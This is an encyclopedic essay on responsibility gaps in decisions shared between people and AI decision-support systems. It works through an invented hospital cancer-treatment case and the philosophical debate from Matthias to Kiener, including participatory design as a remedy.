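# Responsibility gaps in decisions shared between people and AI, and participatory design as a remedy

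## Responsibility in decisions shared between people and AI

A responsibility gap arises when someone should be responsible for an outcome, but no person meets the conditions for responsibility. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether artificial intelligence creates such gaps. Much of the dispute concerns decision support systems, software that gives a score, ranking or recommendation to the person who formally makes a decision. When the decision goes wrong, that person can blame the software, and its developers can blame that person. One proposed remedy is participatory design, in which the people who will use a system or be affected by it share in the decisions about it.

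### A hospital case

The following case is invented but close to one that Bleher and Braun (2022) discuss in *Diffused responsibility*. A hospital uses a system that compares treatments for breast cancer. Its developers trained a neural network on past patients' records and their doctors' decisions, and the system scores surgery, radiotherapy and drug treatment for each new patient. For a woman with a weak heart, surgery gets the highest score. Her doctor is unsure and leans towards radiotherapy, but he follows the system because it has always been right in his experience. The operation does her serious and lasting harm. A review finds that the recommendation was wrong because the training records included very few patients with hearts like hers.

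The doctor chose the operation, but other people shaped that choice, and each of them has something to offer in excuse.

| Who | Part in the outcome | Possible excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Data suppliers (other hospitals) | Provided the past records | The records were accurate, and the suppliers could not know how anyone would use them |
| Developers | Chose the data, built and tested the system | Nobody can trace how the network reaches a single score, and a doctor always had the last word |
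| Hospital managers | Bought the system and set the time doctors have for each case | They relied on the developers' test results and left treatment to the doctors |
| Doctor | Chose surgery | The system had a good record, its workings were hidden, and there was little time to look further |

### Kinds of responsibility

Responsibility for the harm can be causal, moral or legal. Causal responsibility belongs to whoever or whatever brought the harm about, and everyone in the table has some share in it. People are morally responsible if others may fairly praise or blame them, and causing the harm is not enough for that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion he had no reason to expect. He caused it, but he may well deserve no blame. Legal responsibility depends on a country's rules and can fall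 on several parties for the same event. In Germany, as Bleher and Braun explain, the head physician is legally responsible for a hospital department and the management for staff and equipment, while a patient may still sue the attending doctor personally for malpractice.

Backward-looking responsibility means being open to blame, praise or a demand for explanation for something that has happened. Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, divide it into blameworthiness, accountability and liability. Their notion of accountability is close to answerability, which means that others may demand reasons from a person whether or not blame follows. Suppose one person slaps another in the middle of a conversation. The victim may fairly demand an explanation, even if the slap turns out to have come from an uncontrollable seizure. The person who slapped them may also have a duty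 to put things right, for instance by calling a doctor, and some philosophers hold that causing the harm is enough to create that duty. Similarly, before anyone knows whether a doctor deserves blame, a patient may ask him why he chose surgery.

Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to see to it that something happens or that a harm does not. Van de Poel and Sand take their account of it from the political theorist Robert Goodin, who held that a good result alone does not fulfil the duty. The responsible person must make sure that a process exists to bring the result about, check from time to time that it still works, and change it if it does not. A manager with a duty to keep the hospital's system safe need not look at every recommendation, but must make sure that somebody compares the recommendations with patients' outcomes. A manager who did all of this may have fulfilled the duty even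 if a patient came to harm.

### The conditions for blame, and the excuses

Moral responsibility requires moral agency, the general capacities that make a being an appropriate target for praise and blame. Ordinary adults have these capacities, but very young children and animals do not. According to Bleher and Braun, the prevailing opinion is that AI systems also lack full moral agency because they don't have emotion, freedom or self-awareness, although some philosophers treat them as agents of a lesser kind. People looking for someone to blame therefore usually look among the people in the table.

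The control condition requires that a responsible person could have acted otherwise and affected the outcome. Some philosophers think the first requirement is too strict. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt imagined a man who does something for his own reasons while a second man stands ready to make him do it if he wavers. The first man could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza therefore require only what they call guidance control, which means that the action must come from a process that is the person's own and responds to reasons. Van de Poel and Sand adopt this weaker standard for blame. The doctor seems to meet either standard, since he weighed the options and could have chosen radiotherapy. He would have a better excuse if the hospital punished doctors for departing from the ranking.

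The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what the action could lead to. Ignorance is often a good excuse. Alvarez and Littlejohn's *When Ignorance is No Excuse* gives the example of someone who serves tea without knowing that the sugar contains arsenic. Philosophers differ on how exact the knowledge has to be. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. Some philosophers would blame John for the broken arm only if he believed that this kind of injury might follow, while others would require only that he believed someone might get hurt. This difference matters in the hospital, where perhaps nobody foresaw this patient's injury, but a developer could foresee that a system trained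 on past patients would do worse with rare ones.

Software can make the knowledge condition harder to meet. Judges in several American states have used risk scores in sentencing and parole decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) cites a 2016 investigation showing that the judges did not fully understand how the algorithm calculated these scores, partly because it was proprietary.

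Ordinary excuses deny one of these conditions. "He is only four" denies agency, and "I was asleep when it happened" denies control. In the hospital, the data suppliers and managers plead ignorance, the developers plead ignorance and lack of control, and the doctor pleads ignorance and time pressure. Time pressure is a weaker excuse than it sounds. Thompson (2017) observes in *Designing Responsibility* that officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they did not choose the range of options. He compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still decides, and it is fair to ask what other options he had. The doctor, too, might have asked a colleague or postponed the operation.

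Ignorance does not excuse a person who is to blame for being ignorant. Suppose John took the button for a light switch because he had thrown away the operating booklet unread. He could have informed himself and had a duty to do so, and most philosophers trace the blame back to that earlier failure. Holly Smith called such failures "benighting acts". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes a pilot who begins take-off without knowing that the gust lock is still on. If she is to blame for not knowing, she is to blame for the take-off. Thompson extends the point to large organisations. Executives who should have known that a certain kind of mistake was probable can be held responsible for it, even if they did not foresee what a particular subordinate would do. By this standard, not knowing how the system performs on patients with heart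 disease does not excuse a manager who never asked.

Several philosophers, among them Michael Zimmerman and Neil Levy, would excuse many more people. They argue that a benighting act deserves blame only if the person knew at the time that it was wrong, or was to blame for not knowing. People seldom choose ignorance knowing that they should not, so blame becomes rare. Critics reply that people could then avoid blame by not thinking about the morality of what they do. This objection is especially strong in organisations, where staff may have good reason not to ask questions.

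### Degrees of human involvement

How much control the doctor had also depends on how the hospital combined his judgement with the software. In hybrid decision-making, an AI system's output and a person's judgement both shape one decision. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the computer science, distinguishes three designs. Under human oversight, the machine makes a prediction and a person accepts or rejects it. In "learning to abstain", another program assigns each case to either the machine or the person to decide alone. In "learning together", the person and the machine correct each other's reasoning over as many rounds as they need to reach an answer.

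What happens if the person does nothing matters a great deal for responsibility. If software only advises a doctor, the doctor may ignore it, and no treatment begins until he decides. A hospital could instead have the software draw up the order for surgery and require the doctor's approval, or let the order take effect unless the doctor stopped it within, say, an hour. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) draw the important line between approval and veto. Approval is a "gate" because the process produces nothing without it, however routine the signature has become. The doctor who gives it is a human in the loop, someone who must review or approve an AI output before it takes effect. A veto is a "switch", and the process finishes unless someone intervenes. Someone who reads the logs once a week has even less power, because they can change only later decisions.

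Nobody in the hospital case would have operated without the doctor's decision, but that does not make his judgement independent. Baum and Laux contrast a radiologist, who studies a mammogram and the patient's history alongside the software's flags, with a surgeon who sees structures beneath the tissue through an augmented-reality display and could not have formed the same judgement without it. The hospital doctor had a view of his own, but he set it aside and based his decision on the machine's score.

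### Gaps, diffusion and many hands

An inquiry into the operation could fail because the doctor, the managers and the developers might each be responsible and nobody has settled which of them is, a problem called diffusion of responsibility. The inquiry could also fail because every excuse in the table is sound, which would leave a responsibility gap. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility gaps*, says a gap exists when the leading theories of moral responsibility assign less responsibility than strong intuitions suggest somebody should bear. One can therefore contest an alleged gap by finding more responsibility or by doubting the intuition.

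Bleher and Braun think that diffusion of responsibility turns into a gap when institutions manage it badly, and that a hospital can prevent such gaps by sorting out its responsibilities in time. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the gap widens as people lose control over what their machines do. Social psychologists use "diffusion of responsibility" in a related sense, to describe bystanders who fail to act because none of them feels responsible enough.

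Organisations had difficulty assigning responsibility long before they used AI. Thompson (1980) described how so many public officials contribute to a policy in so many ways that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible, which he called the problem of many hands. Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart later defined the problem more strictly, as a case where the collective can reasonably bear moral responsibility for an outcome but none of the individuals can (quoted in a review of their book, *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). Their definition describes a gap in individual responsibility, even if the organisation as a whole remains answerable, whereas Thompson's also fits cases where responsibility is only spread across many people.

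The classic example in computing is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing, the causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports. One operator had grown so used to cryptic error messages, most of them unrelated to patient safety, that she tended to ignore them. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any one person.

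When many people contribute to an outcome, each can also offer the excuse that someone else would have done the same. In an organisation this is often true, because one employee can replace another. But Thompson points out that if the excuse clears one person, it clears all of them. Van de Poel and Sand discuss a case of Gunnar Björnsson's in which three people, unaware of one another, each pour a dose of a substance into a lake, and two doses are enough to poison it. No single person made a difference, yet all three seem responsible. Van de Poel and Sand suggest that it may be enough if a person's act would have made the difference in some possible scenario, for example if one of the other two had stayed at home. They admit that this test may be too weak. But some such test is necessary, because otherwise the doctor could clear himself by showing that any colleague would have followed the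 ranking too.

Thompson concedes that even after blame is carefully divided, the harm an organisation does may exceed the combined faults of its members. He then turns to forward-looking responsibility for how the organisation works. Named overseers should watch for structural defects and either correct them or recommend changes, so that everyone knows whom to blame after the next failure. The overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, but these conflict because inside knowledge tends to come from friendships with the people under scrutiny.

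### Participatory design

Participatory design also shifts attention from the single decision to the arrangements behind it, but it lets the people who work with a system or live with its results help shape those arrangements. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, trace it to projects that researchers and Scandinavian trade unions ran together from the late 1970s, when workers feared that computers would replace them or take the skill out of their jobs. The workers claimed a democratic right to influence how employers introduced computers, and during the 1980s the same concerns reached care work such as nursing. A core principle is mutual learning, in which designers study how people currently work while those people learn what the technology could do. Taking part in this way might restore responsibility, because a doctor who had helped design the hospital's system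 might know more about its weak points and have more say over how it worked.

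## The argument that nobody can be held responsible

### Machines that nobody can predict

In 2004 Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, gave what is still the standard argument that AI creates such gaps. He starts from the way people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. A manufacturer specifies what a device will do, and the operating manual passes control to the operator, who can then use the device in a predictable way. Even a candle has an implicit manual. If a normal candle burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. In both cases responsibility goes to whoever had control, and Matthias thinks that learning machines leave nobody with enough of it. His argument has these steps:

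1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
2. Control requires knowledge of the relevant facts and a choice among alternatives based on them, so people who cannot predict a machine's behaviour do not have enough control over it.
3. The makers and operators of learning machines cannot predict, even in principle, how those machines will behave.
4. Makers and operators are therefore not responsible for what learning machines do, and it would be unjust to treat them as if they were.

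Most of the paper defends the third step. Someone who writes a conventional program can inspect every instruction in it, so any error is the programmer's own. A neural network contains no list of instructions or facts. Its makers can run test cases and watch the results, but they cannot look up what it has or hasn't learned. A machine that keeps learning in use is even harder to predict. Matthias describes a 90-floor office tower whose 16 lifts learn by trial and error where people are waiting. The lifts can adapt to a week-long conference on one floor only if they sometimes try things that turn out badly, so the designer has to allow errors. If a lift leaves an executive stranded for half an hour and he misses an important meeting, the manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible, but could not have predicted this wait.

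Matthias argues in a footnote that knowing how often such failures happen does not help to settle whether the manufacturer is responsible, since a statistic is no guarantee against a particular error. This claim is important to his argument because, if foreseeing that somebody might get hurt is enough for blame, a known failure rate could be all the knowledge needed to blame the manufacturer. He does allow that a manufacturer who failed to warn buyers of the dangers might be responsible for selling the lifts, but he treats this as separate from responsibility for the executive's wait.

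Society must then either stop using learning machines or accept a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. Matthias considers the first option unrealistic, since tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis are too complex for simple programs that people can verify. He accepts that some harms have no culprit. If a NASA technician loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. But he worries that such cases will multiply until they undermine both moral practice and liability law.

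### When a person makes the final decision

Matthias writes about machines that act "without human intervention", which the hospital's system does not do. His closest example to the hospital's case is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images of biopsies. Its programmers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms, although a false alarm can cause a patient great distress and expense. A doctor could check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but Matthias answers that the program exists for places without an experienced pathologist, and that nobody would need the machine if an expert could always check it. This answer does not apply to a hospital that buys software to help the doctors it already has.

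In such a hospital, the argument still applies to the developers, who cannot predict each score, but it is weaker than in the office tower. If their network stopped learning before the hospital bought it, they could test the same version that the doctors use. They could also count the patients with weak hearts in the training records, even if they could not see inside the network.

The third step has to change for the doctor. He doesn't need to predict the score, because it is on his screen, but he does need to know whether it is right. Matthias gives a reason to think he often cannot know. He says nobody can supervise a machine that has an informational advantage over its operator, and a machine can have that advantage even if a person approves every decision. The doctor can stop the operation, but he may be unable to tell when he should.

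### Four gaps instead of one

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps, and that machine learning is only one of the causes. They call his the culpability gap, which occurs when someone's wrong behaviour causes harm and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. Their example is a crash of a partly automated car. The driver, the car maker, two software companies, the other drivers whose data improved the system and several public agencies all had some influence. The crash was avoidable, but no individual could have predicted or prevented it. AI worsens the older problem of many hands by adding systems that are hard to predict and explain.

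The hospital has a culpability gap if every excuse offered after the operation is sound. The patient may then get no compensation, and future developers have less reason to be careful. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also repeat the philosopher John Danaher's warning that people who want a culprit and cannot find one may settle for a scapegoat. The doctor is the most likely scapegoat because he made the final decision.

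Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use "moral accountability" for the ordinary expectation that people will explain their actions to one another, which is close to answerability. A gap in moral accountability can exist even if nobody did anything wrong. Long chains of contributors make explanations harder to give, and so do neural networks that even their designers cannot interpret. Commercial secrecy can have the same effect even when the software's makers understand it. If the patient asks why he chose surgery, the doctor can truthfully say that the system ranked it first and had always been right before. He is still answerable to her, but he cannot say what it was about her case that put surgery ahead of radiotherapy.

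Officials also owe explanations to the public. The political scientist Mark Bovens describes public accountability as a relationship in which officials must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. Officials who dealt with citizens face to face used to have considerable discretion. Much of it has moved to the programmers who turn legislation into software and the analysts who choose the data. The public rarely sees the work of these programmers and analysts, many of whom work for private contractors. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018), which describes contractors who could not or would not explain the mistakes of systems that some American states used to allocate welfare benefits. If the hospital is public, a health ministry might ask why patients with weak hearts did badly there. The managers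 might refer the question to the developers, who regard the network as a trade secret, and the developers might point to records from other hospitals.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call forward-looking responsibility "active responsibility", and a gap in it can exist before anyone is harmed. Sometimes people do not recognise a duty. An IT manager may sincerely believe that her products benefit the public and that protecting users' privacy is not her job. Others recognise the duty but lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. Soldiers may know the laws of war but have too little training with a new AI weapon to obey them under pressure from their superiors. Both failures could occur in the hospital. The developers might have considered their work finished once average accuracy was high, while the managers assumed that rare patients were the developers' concern. The doctor might have known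 that he should question the ranking but never learned how.

The four gaps do not show that nobody is responsible, because one gap can close another. If the developers knew that they should test the system on rare patients and did not, their neglect is a gap in active responsibility, but it also gives the patient someone to blame. If they reasonably believed that the hospital would run those tests, that belief helps to excuse them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore reject Matthias's view that the problem is intractable, which they call "fatalism". They argue that it can be fair to blame a well-trained military commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable weapon, even if he could not have predicted which civilians it would kill. They propose to prevent gaps through meaningful human control, which requires a system to respond to relevant human reasons and its behaviour to be traceable to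 a person who understands it.

### The user who cannot check the system

It is still unclear whether the doctor has a good excuse. In 1998 the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven made an argument about people in the doctor's position, the users of expert systems, which are computers that supply information or advice for human decisions. *How to be a responsible slave* (Rooksby, 2009) sets out the argument and criticises it. Van den Hoven begins with a kind of workplace he calls an epistemic niche, which meets four conditions. The hospital clearly meets three of them.

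| Condition | Meaning | Hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Inscrutability | Nobody can see, or keep track of, everything the computers do | Nobody can trace how the network reaches a score |
| Pressure | The user must decide, has very little time and cannot get outside expertise | The doctor had little time, but he might have asked a colleague or postponed the operation |
| Error | The system may contain bugs, a faulty model of the world or flaws that testing cannot reveal | The training records included very few patients with weak hearts |
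| Opacity | For these reasons, the user cannot question the system as people question a human expert | The doctor could not ask the system why it preferred surgery |

The argument also relies on the philosopher John Hardwig's idea of epistemic dependence. A person depends on an expert in this sense if she cannot assess a claim herself but has good reason to believe that the expert has good reason to believe it. Hardwig's example is his own dependence on physicists for the truth of the theory of relativity. Van den Hoven calls people "epistemically enslaved" if they work in an epistemic niche and depend in this way on the system there.

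Such a user does not know the grounds for what the system tells her, so she cannot make up her own mind about it. She therefore cannot decide for herself what to do, or fully justify her actions to others. Both abilities are part of being an autonomous moral person. In *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, van den Hoven writes that the "cognitive reach" of such users exceeds their "moral grasp". He concludes that the user is not morally responsible for a disaster that results from her use of the system, even though she helped to cause it.

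A newer version of the argument concerns the choice between following the system and departing from it. *Physicians’ Professional Role in Clinical Care* (Pozzi and van den Hoven, 2023) argues that because AI arguably gives doctors the most advanced support available, they have a moral reason to follow it unless they have solid independent grounds for doing otherwise. In an epistemic niche, they often cannot obtain such grounds in time. A doctor who departs from the output then takes a moral risk that he cannot justify "then and there". One example is an intensive care system that predicts circulatory failure so that staff can intervene early. A doctor who gets a warning but sees nothing wrong with the patient has only weak evidence against the warning, since the system is supposed to detect trouble before it is obvious. *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral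 implications* (Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven, 2025) calls dependence on such a system harmful when a doctor's inability to check an output creates a moral obligation to comply with it.

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, compare an AI diagnosis with a second opinion from another doctor. When two doctors disagree, each can give reasons, and the doctor in charge can then explain why one diagnosis is better. A diagnostic system may be just as accurate without being able to exchange reasons, which makes it what they call "unchallengeable". The doctor in charge must either adopt a recommendation he cannot confirm or reject it without being able to sufficiently explain why. Kempt and Nagel conclude that this leaves a responsibility gap even though a person makes the final decision.

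This is a stronger case for a gap in hybrid decision-making than Matthias's, because it does not require the machine to act alone or the doctor to be careless. *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* (2025), a systematic review, nevertheless found that most authors expect doctors to remain responsible for the consequences even when they delegate many clinical tasks to AI. If Kempt and Nagel are right, however, a hospital can make a doctor formally responsible for a decision without giving him what he needs to defend it.

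### Rooksby's objections

Rooksby objects that dependence of this kind is very common. She relies on her mechanic and the makers of her power tools, but she could not competently cross-examine them, and any of them might have made a mistake she would never notice. Only the pressure condition goes beyond ordinary dependence on experts, and people often have to decide quickly too. If all this removed responsibility, people would be responsible for far less than they normally assume. Rooksby points out that ordinary equipment also fails in ways that nobody can fairly trace to its designer or builder, so computers are not a special case just because they, unlike a mechanic, cannot take the blame for a mistake. Her objection suggests that van den Hoven's argument excuses too many people, but it does not show where the argument goes wrong.

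Rooksby thinks one of van den Hoven's mistakes is to claim that users have no choice but to believe the system. He reasons that people cannot choose their beliefs and that training has taught these users to treat the system's information as accurate. Rooksby answers with a distinction from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. To believe something is to feel that it is true, whereas to accept it is to decide to use it as a premise in one's reasoning, with or without that feeling. For example, a worker in a control tower might see a plane heading for a runway that the computer lists as clear. The worker may believe what she sees and still accept the computer's information, because the computer is usually more reliable than she is. If there is a crash, she can say that it was rational to defer to the computer, but not that it compelled her to.

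The hospital doctor did much the same when he leaned towards radiotherapy and followed the ranking because of its good record. He reached that decision by reasoning that he can explain and defend. The distinction therefore weakens the 1998 argument that users are excused because they cannot think for themselves. It weakens the version for doctors less. Pozzi and van den Hoven can agree that a doctor accepts an output without believing it, because they argue that he could not justify doing anything else. Rooksby herself concedes that a user may have no reasonable alternative to accepting the system's output.

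She also argues that users often have discretion over what to do with the information. In a case that van den Hoven had discussed, French police officers shot and killed a driver after false information from a computer led them to believe that the car was stolen. Rooksby is willing to grant that the officers had to accept the record. But they still had to decide how to respond, and she assumes that they could have done something less deadly. She uses a test from the philosopher Ronald Milo, under which ignorance is a valid excuse only if the person could not have avoided the act, given the ignorance, and could not reasonably have been expected to avoid the ignorance. The officers could have avoided the shooting even if the car had been stolen, so they are answerable for it. Rooksby treats whether they also deserve blame as a further question.

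This objection works best for systems that supply facts. The police computer reported whether the car was stolen and left the officers to decide what to do about it. The hospital's system compares treatments, so a doctor who accepts its output has already accepted an answer about what to do. Rooksby sees this difficulty and allows that people who receive orders from a system may have no real choice. The hospital doctor's position lies between these cases, because the system ranked the treatments but didn't order him to use one.

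A doctor may also know things about a patient that are not in the system's data. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of internal bleeding. A well-tested system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while an experienced doctor prefers to give no treatment and watch the patient closely. The patient is stable and afraid of taking blood thinners again after a bad experience with them. Clinical guidelines give no definite answer for such cases. The doctor cannot see how the system reached its recommendation, but she can state her own reasons for departing from it. The recommendation might also lead her to reconsider and choose a shorter course of the drug.

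This invented case cannot show how often doctors have such reasons, but it does show that they can have them even when the system is opaque and the decision is urgent. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) argues that a doctor does not become legally liable merely by declining to follow an AI prediction.

### What remains of the argument

The argument still excuses some users. Suppose a doctor on a night shift in intensive care gets a warning of circulatory failure. She has good reason to trust the system, no evidence of her own against it, only minutes to act, and nobody to ask. If she treats the patient and the warning turns out to be false, it would be unfair to blame her for the harm the treatment does. She is still answerable in a limited way, since she can explain why it was reasonable to follow the warning.

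The doctor who chose surgery has a weaker excuse. He had his own opinion of the patient, and he might have postponed the operation. It is also doubtful that he was epistemically dependent on the system in Hardwig's sense. That would require a good reason to trust this particular recommendation, and he had only the system's record with his earlier patients. If few of them had weak hearts, he could infer little from that record about how the system would do with this patient. He may not have known how few such patients the developers had used, but he knew that her condition was unusual, which should have made him more cautious.

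Even if the user has a perfect excuse, that does not prove there is a responsibility gap, because other people created the conditions in which she works. Managers decide how much time doctors have for each case and whether a colleague is available at night, and developers decide what the system shows about its own limits. Van den Hoven himself wanted to do more than excuse users, so he assigned them and IT professionals a meta-task responsibility, a duty to ensure that conditions allow a task to be done without harm. Pozzi and van den Hoven likewise expect designers to shape the niche so that doctors can act responsibly in it.

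The gap is therefore complete only if van den Hoven's argument excuses the user and Matthias's excuses everyone who built, bought or set up the system. The second condition is hard to meet in the hospital case, because the developers and managers had far longer to think than the doctor did and could foresee poor results for rare patients without predicting any individual score.

The argument is more convincing when nobody had reason to expect the failure. Van den Hoven's error condition includes faults that appear only when separate systems are connected. Suppose the hospital's system and its records software each worked properly alone but produced a false score together, and every reasonable test had missed the fault. If the doctor on duty had to act at once and had no evidence against the score, everyone involved might have a sound excuse.

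## The arguments that the gap is absent, avoidable or tolerable

Matthias thinks that if everyone involved has a sound excuse, nobody is responsible and society has lost something it needs. Philosophers have attacked both parts of this claim. Some argue that people are responsible after all, perhaps too many people, and others think institutions can prevent a gap by settling responsibilities early. A few accept that gaps exist and argue that people are sometimes better off with them.

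### Responsibility without direct control

Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) opposes both the pessimists who want to restrict or ban AI and the optimists who hope to bridge the gap, because both assume that the technology has created one. Tigard argues that people already assign responsibility in complicated situations, often without requiring direct control. Bleher and Braun illustrate his point with dog owners, who are usually responsible, legally and morally, for the damage their dogs do, even if they had no direct control over the dog and could not foresee the harm. People can presumably assign responsibility for unpredictable software in the same way.

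Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises another of Tigard's arguments. If people can trace responsibility for an accident to a human being, there is no gap. If they cannot, and the machine is not a suitable target either, then it was a mistake to demand that someone be responsible, so there is still no gap.

Someone who believes in gaps can answer both arguments. The pet example is most convincing about compensation. The owner may have to pay for a bite, but whether she deserves blame depends on whether she knew the dog was aggressive or left the gate open, so the conditions of knowledge and control still matter. A dog also has an obvious owner, whereas in the hospital the developers, the managers and the doctor could each say that someone else is responsible for the AI.

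In the second argument, Tigard dismisses the intuition that someone should be responsible, because nobody fits the role. But that is the situation Da Silva calls a gap. Tigard would need a separate reason to distrust the intuition, such as the philosopher Steven Kraaijeveld's argument that people's desire for retribution is a poor guide to who deserves blame.

Tigard's trust in existing practices comes from the philosopher Peter Strawson. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) is also the starting point for Tollon's *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2022). Strawson argued that people hold one another responsible through emotions such as resentment and guilt, which he called reactive attitudes. These emotions respond to the will behind an action. In Tollon's example, an airline passenger has good reason to resent a neighbour who smirks and pours a drink over her,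 but not one who spills it on her during turbulence.

People suspend these attitudes when circumstances, such as turbulence, excuse a normal adult, or when someone, such as a small child, is exempt because of what he is. Tollon argues that AI systems are also exempt, in each of the three senses of responsibility he takes from the philosopher David Shoemaker.

| Sense | What people respond to | Typical attitudes | Why AI systems are exempt |
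|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | A person's character | Admiration, disdain | They do not care about anything |
| Answerability | The quality of a person's judgement | Pride, regret | They can produce technical explanations but cannot justify a decision |
| Accountability | Whether a person took others' interests into account | Resentment, indignation | They cannot weigh anyone's interests |

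Tollon concludes that AI does not undermine the practice of holding people responsible. But Matthias already agrees that machines are not responsible, and exempting them does not show that any human is responsible. Tollon also concedes that a gap may still appear in "a broader, social sense". Bystanders who see a driverless car hurt someone may feel angry and then find that nobody is a fitting target.

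Tollon thinks one of Tigard's later proposals might reduce such frustration. Designers could build systems that give users simple answers about their output, such as why a streaming service recommends a certain show. In the hospital, a message that the training records included few patients like this one might have changed the doctor's decision. But Tollon warns that companies could write soothing answers to hide ethical problems.

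Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), call much of this debate "old wine in new bottles" because it repeats a dispute that followed Strawson's essay. On the traditional view, certain facts about a person, such as her control and knowledge, make her responsible, and others should hold her responsible only if those facts are true of her. On the view many readers find in Strawson, the practice of holding people responsible comes first and determines who is responsible. Oimann and Tollon attribute the second view to Tigard and the first to most people who believe in gaps.

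The second view awkwardly implies that robots might be responsible, because it lets practice settle the matter, and a growing number of psychological studies have found that people tend to blame robots. Its defenders usually reply that an attitude must also be fitting, meaning there must be a reason to feel it. But Tollon explains why anger at a machine is not fitting by pointing to what machines cannot do, which is close to the traditional approach.

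Johannes Himmelreich denies the gap but keeps that approach. According to Oimann and Tollon, he argues that a military commander who uses an autonomous weapon may have no control over a particular harm but does control the risk of it, and that this is enough for responsibility. Heather Roff, who believes in gaps, accepts that careless programmers may be partly responsible, but thinks that to answer for a wrongful act they would have had to know to some degree that it would occur. Robert Sparrow adds that a machine may learn so much from its surroundings that its decisions reflect its experience more than its original program.

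Sparrow's point hardly applies to a network that stopped learning before the hospital bought it. Himmelreich's argument also fits the hospital's case well, because the network's developers decided how much risk to accept for rare kinds of patient when they chose the training records and the tests.

### Too many responsible people

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further and argues that harm caused by AI usually leaves many people responsible. He means that they are answerable, which he thinks can be true even of people who did nothing wrong. His main example is a case of Bernard Williams's in which a lorry driver kills a child through sheer bad luck. Kiener's argument runs as follows:

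1. If someone does not do what she had reason to do, the reason does not disappear. She now has a reason to do the next best thing.
2. Drivers have an obligation to guard against accidents. If one happens anyway, the driver has not achieved what the precautions were for, even if he took every one of them.
3. The next best thing for him to do includes answering to the child's family. Shrugging off the death as bad luck would be disrespectful and would harm them further.
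4. A person is therefore answerable for a harm if he caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, whether or not he was at fault.
5. When an AI system causes harm, many of the people who developed and used it meet both conditions.
6. Many people are therefore answerable for the harm.

The first step comes from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who argues that a parent who has reason to take her children to the beach today, and fails to, should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. Kiener extends this idea to people who have done everything that others could reasonably expect of them, and calls the result strict moral answerability. It differs from strict liability in law, under which a person may have to pay or face punishment however careful he was. A careful driver can escape blame by showing his care, but he still owes the family that account.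 Kiener thinks the argument is the best explanation of what people expect of the driver, though he does not regard it as a proof.

The fifth step depends on how small a contribution can be and still make someone answerable. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that makes a car speed up when its sensors detect a clear road, and it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for one. Dan, the car's owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. The car crashes only because both things happen together. Kiener holds that both people are answerable, because one person's responsibility does not shrink when others share it. A minor contributor may have a weaker duty to answer, but still has one. Someone whose faulty backup system would have caused the same crash, but never came into operation, is not answerable for it.

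Kiener accepts that this abundance is a problem. There are too many answerable people to question them all in practice, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. In his view, this dilemma replaces the responsibility gap. He suggests that people could help resolve it by volunteering to answer.

Kiener's account gives the patient more than Matthias's does, because the doctor, the managers and the developers could not dismiss her by showing that they had been careful. It is harder to apply to the data suppliers. Kiener assumes that everyone involved in developing and using an AI system has an obligation to guard against the harms it may cause, but a hospital that shared accurate records years earlier might reasonably deny this.

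Some philosophers would reject the fourth step. Shoemaker thinks the lorry driver is not answerable, because the accident does not reflect any judgement of his. People who believe in gaps can also accept everything Kiener says about answering and still think a gap remains. On Kiener's account, the driver may simply answer that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control, which is the kind of excuse that leads Matthias to conclude that nobody is to blame.

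Kiener replies that a gap exists only when responsibility is both absent and needed. Once there is a fair and workable system in which people answer for harm, he sees no need for blame unless an inquiry finds someone at fault. But his own dilemma is that no such system exists yet. Answering for harm also does not pay for the patient's care. He believes having to answer would encourage people to be careful, but he gives no evidence that it would do so as effectively as the prospect of blame.

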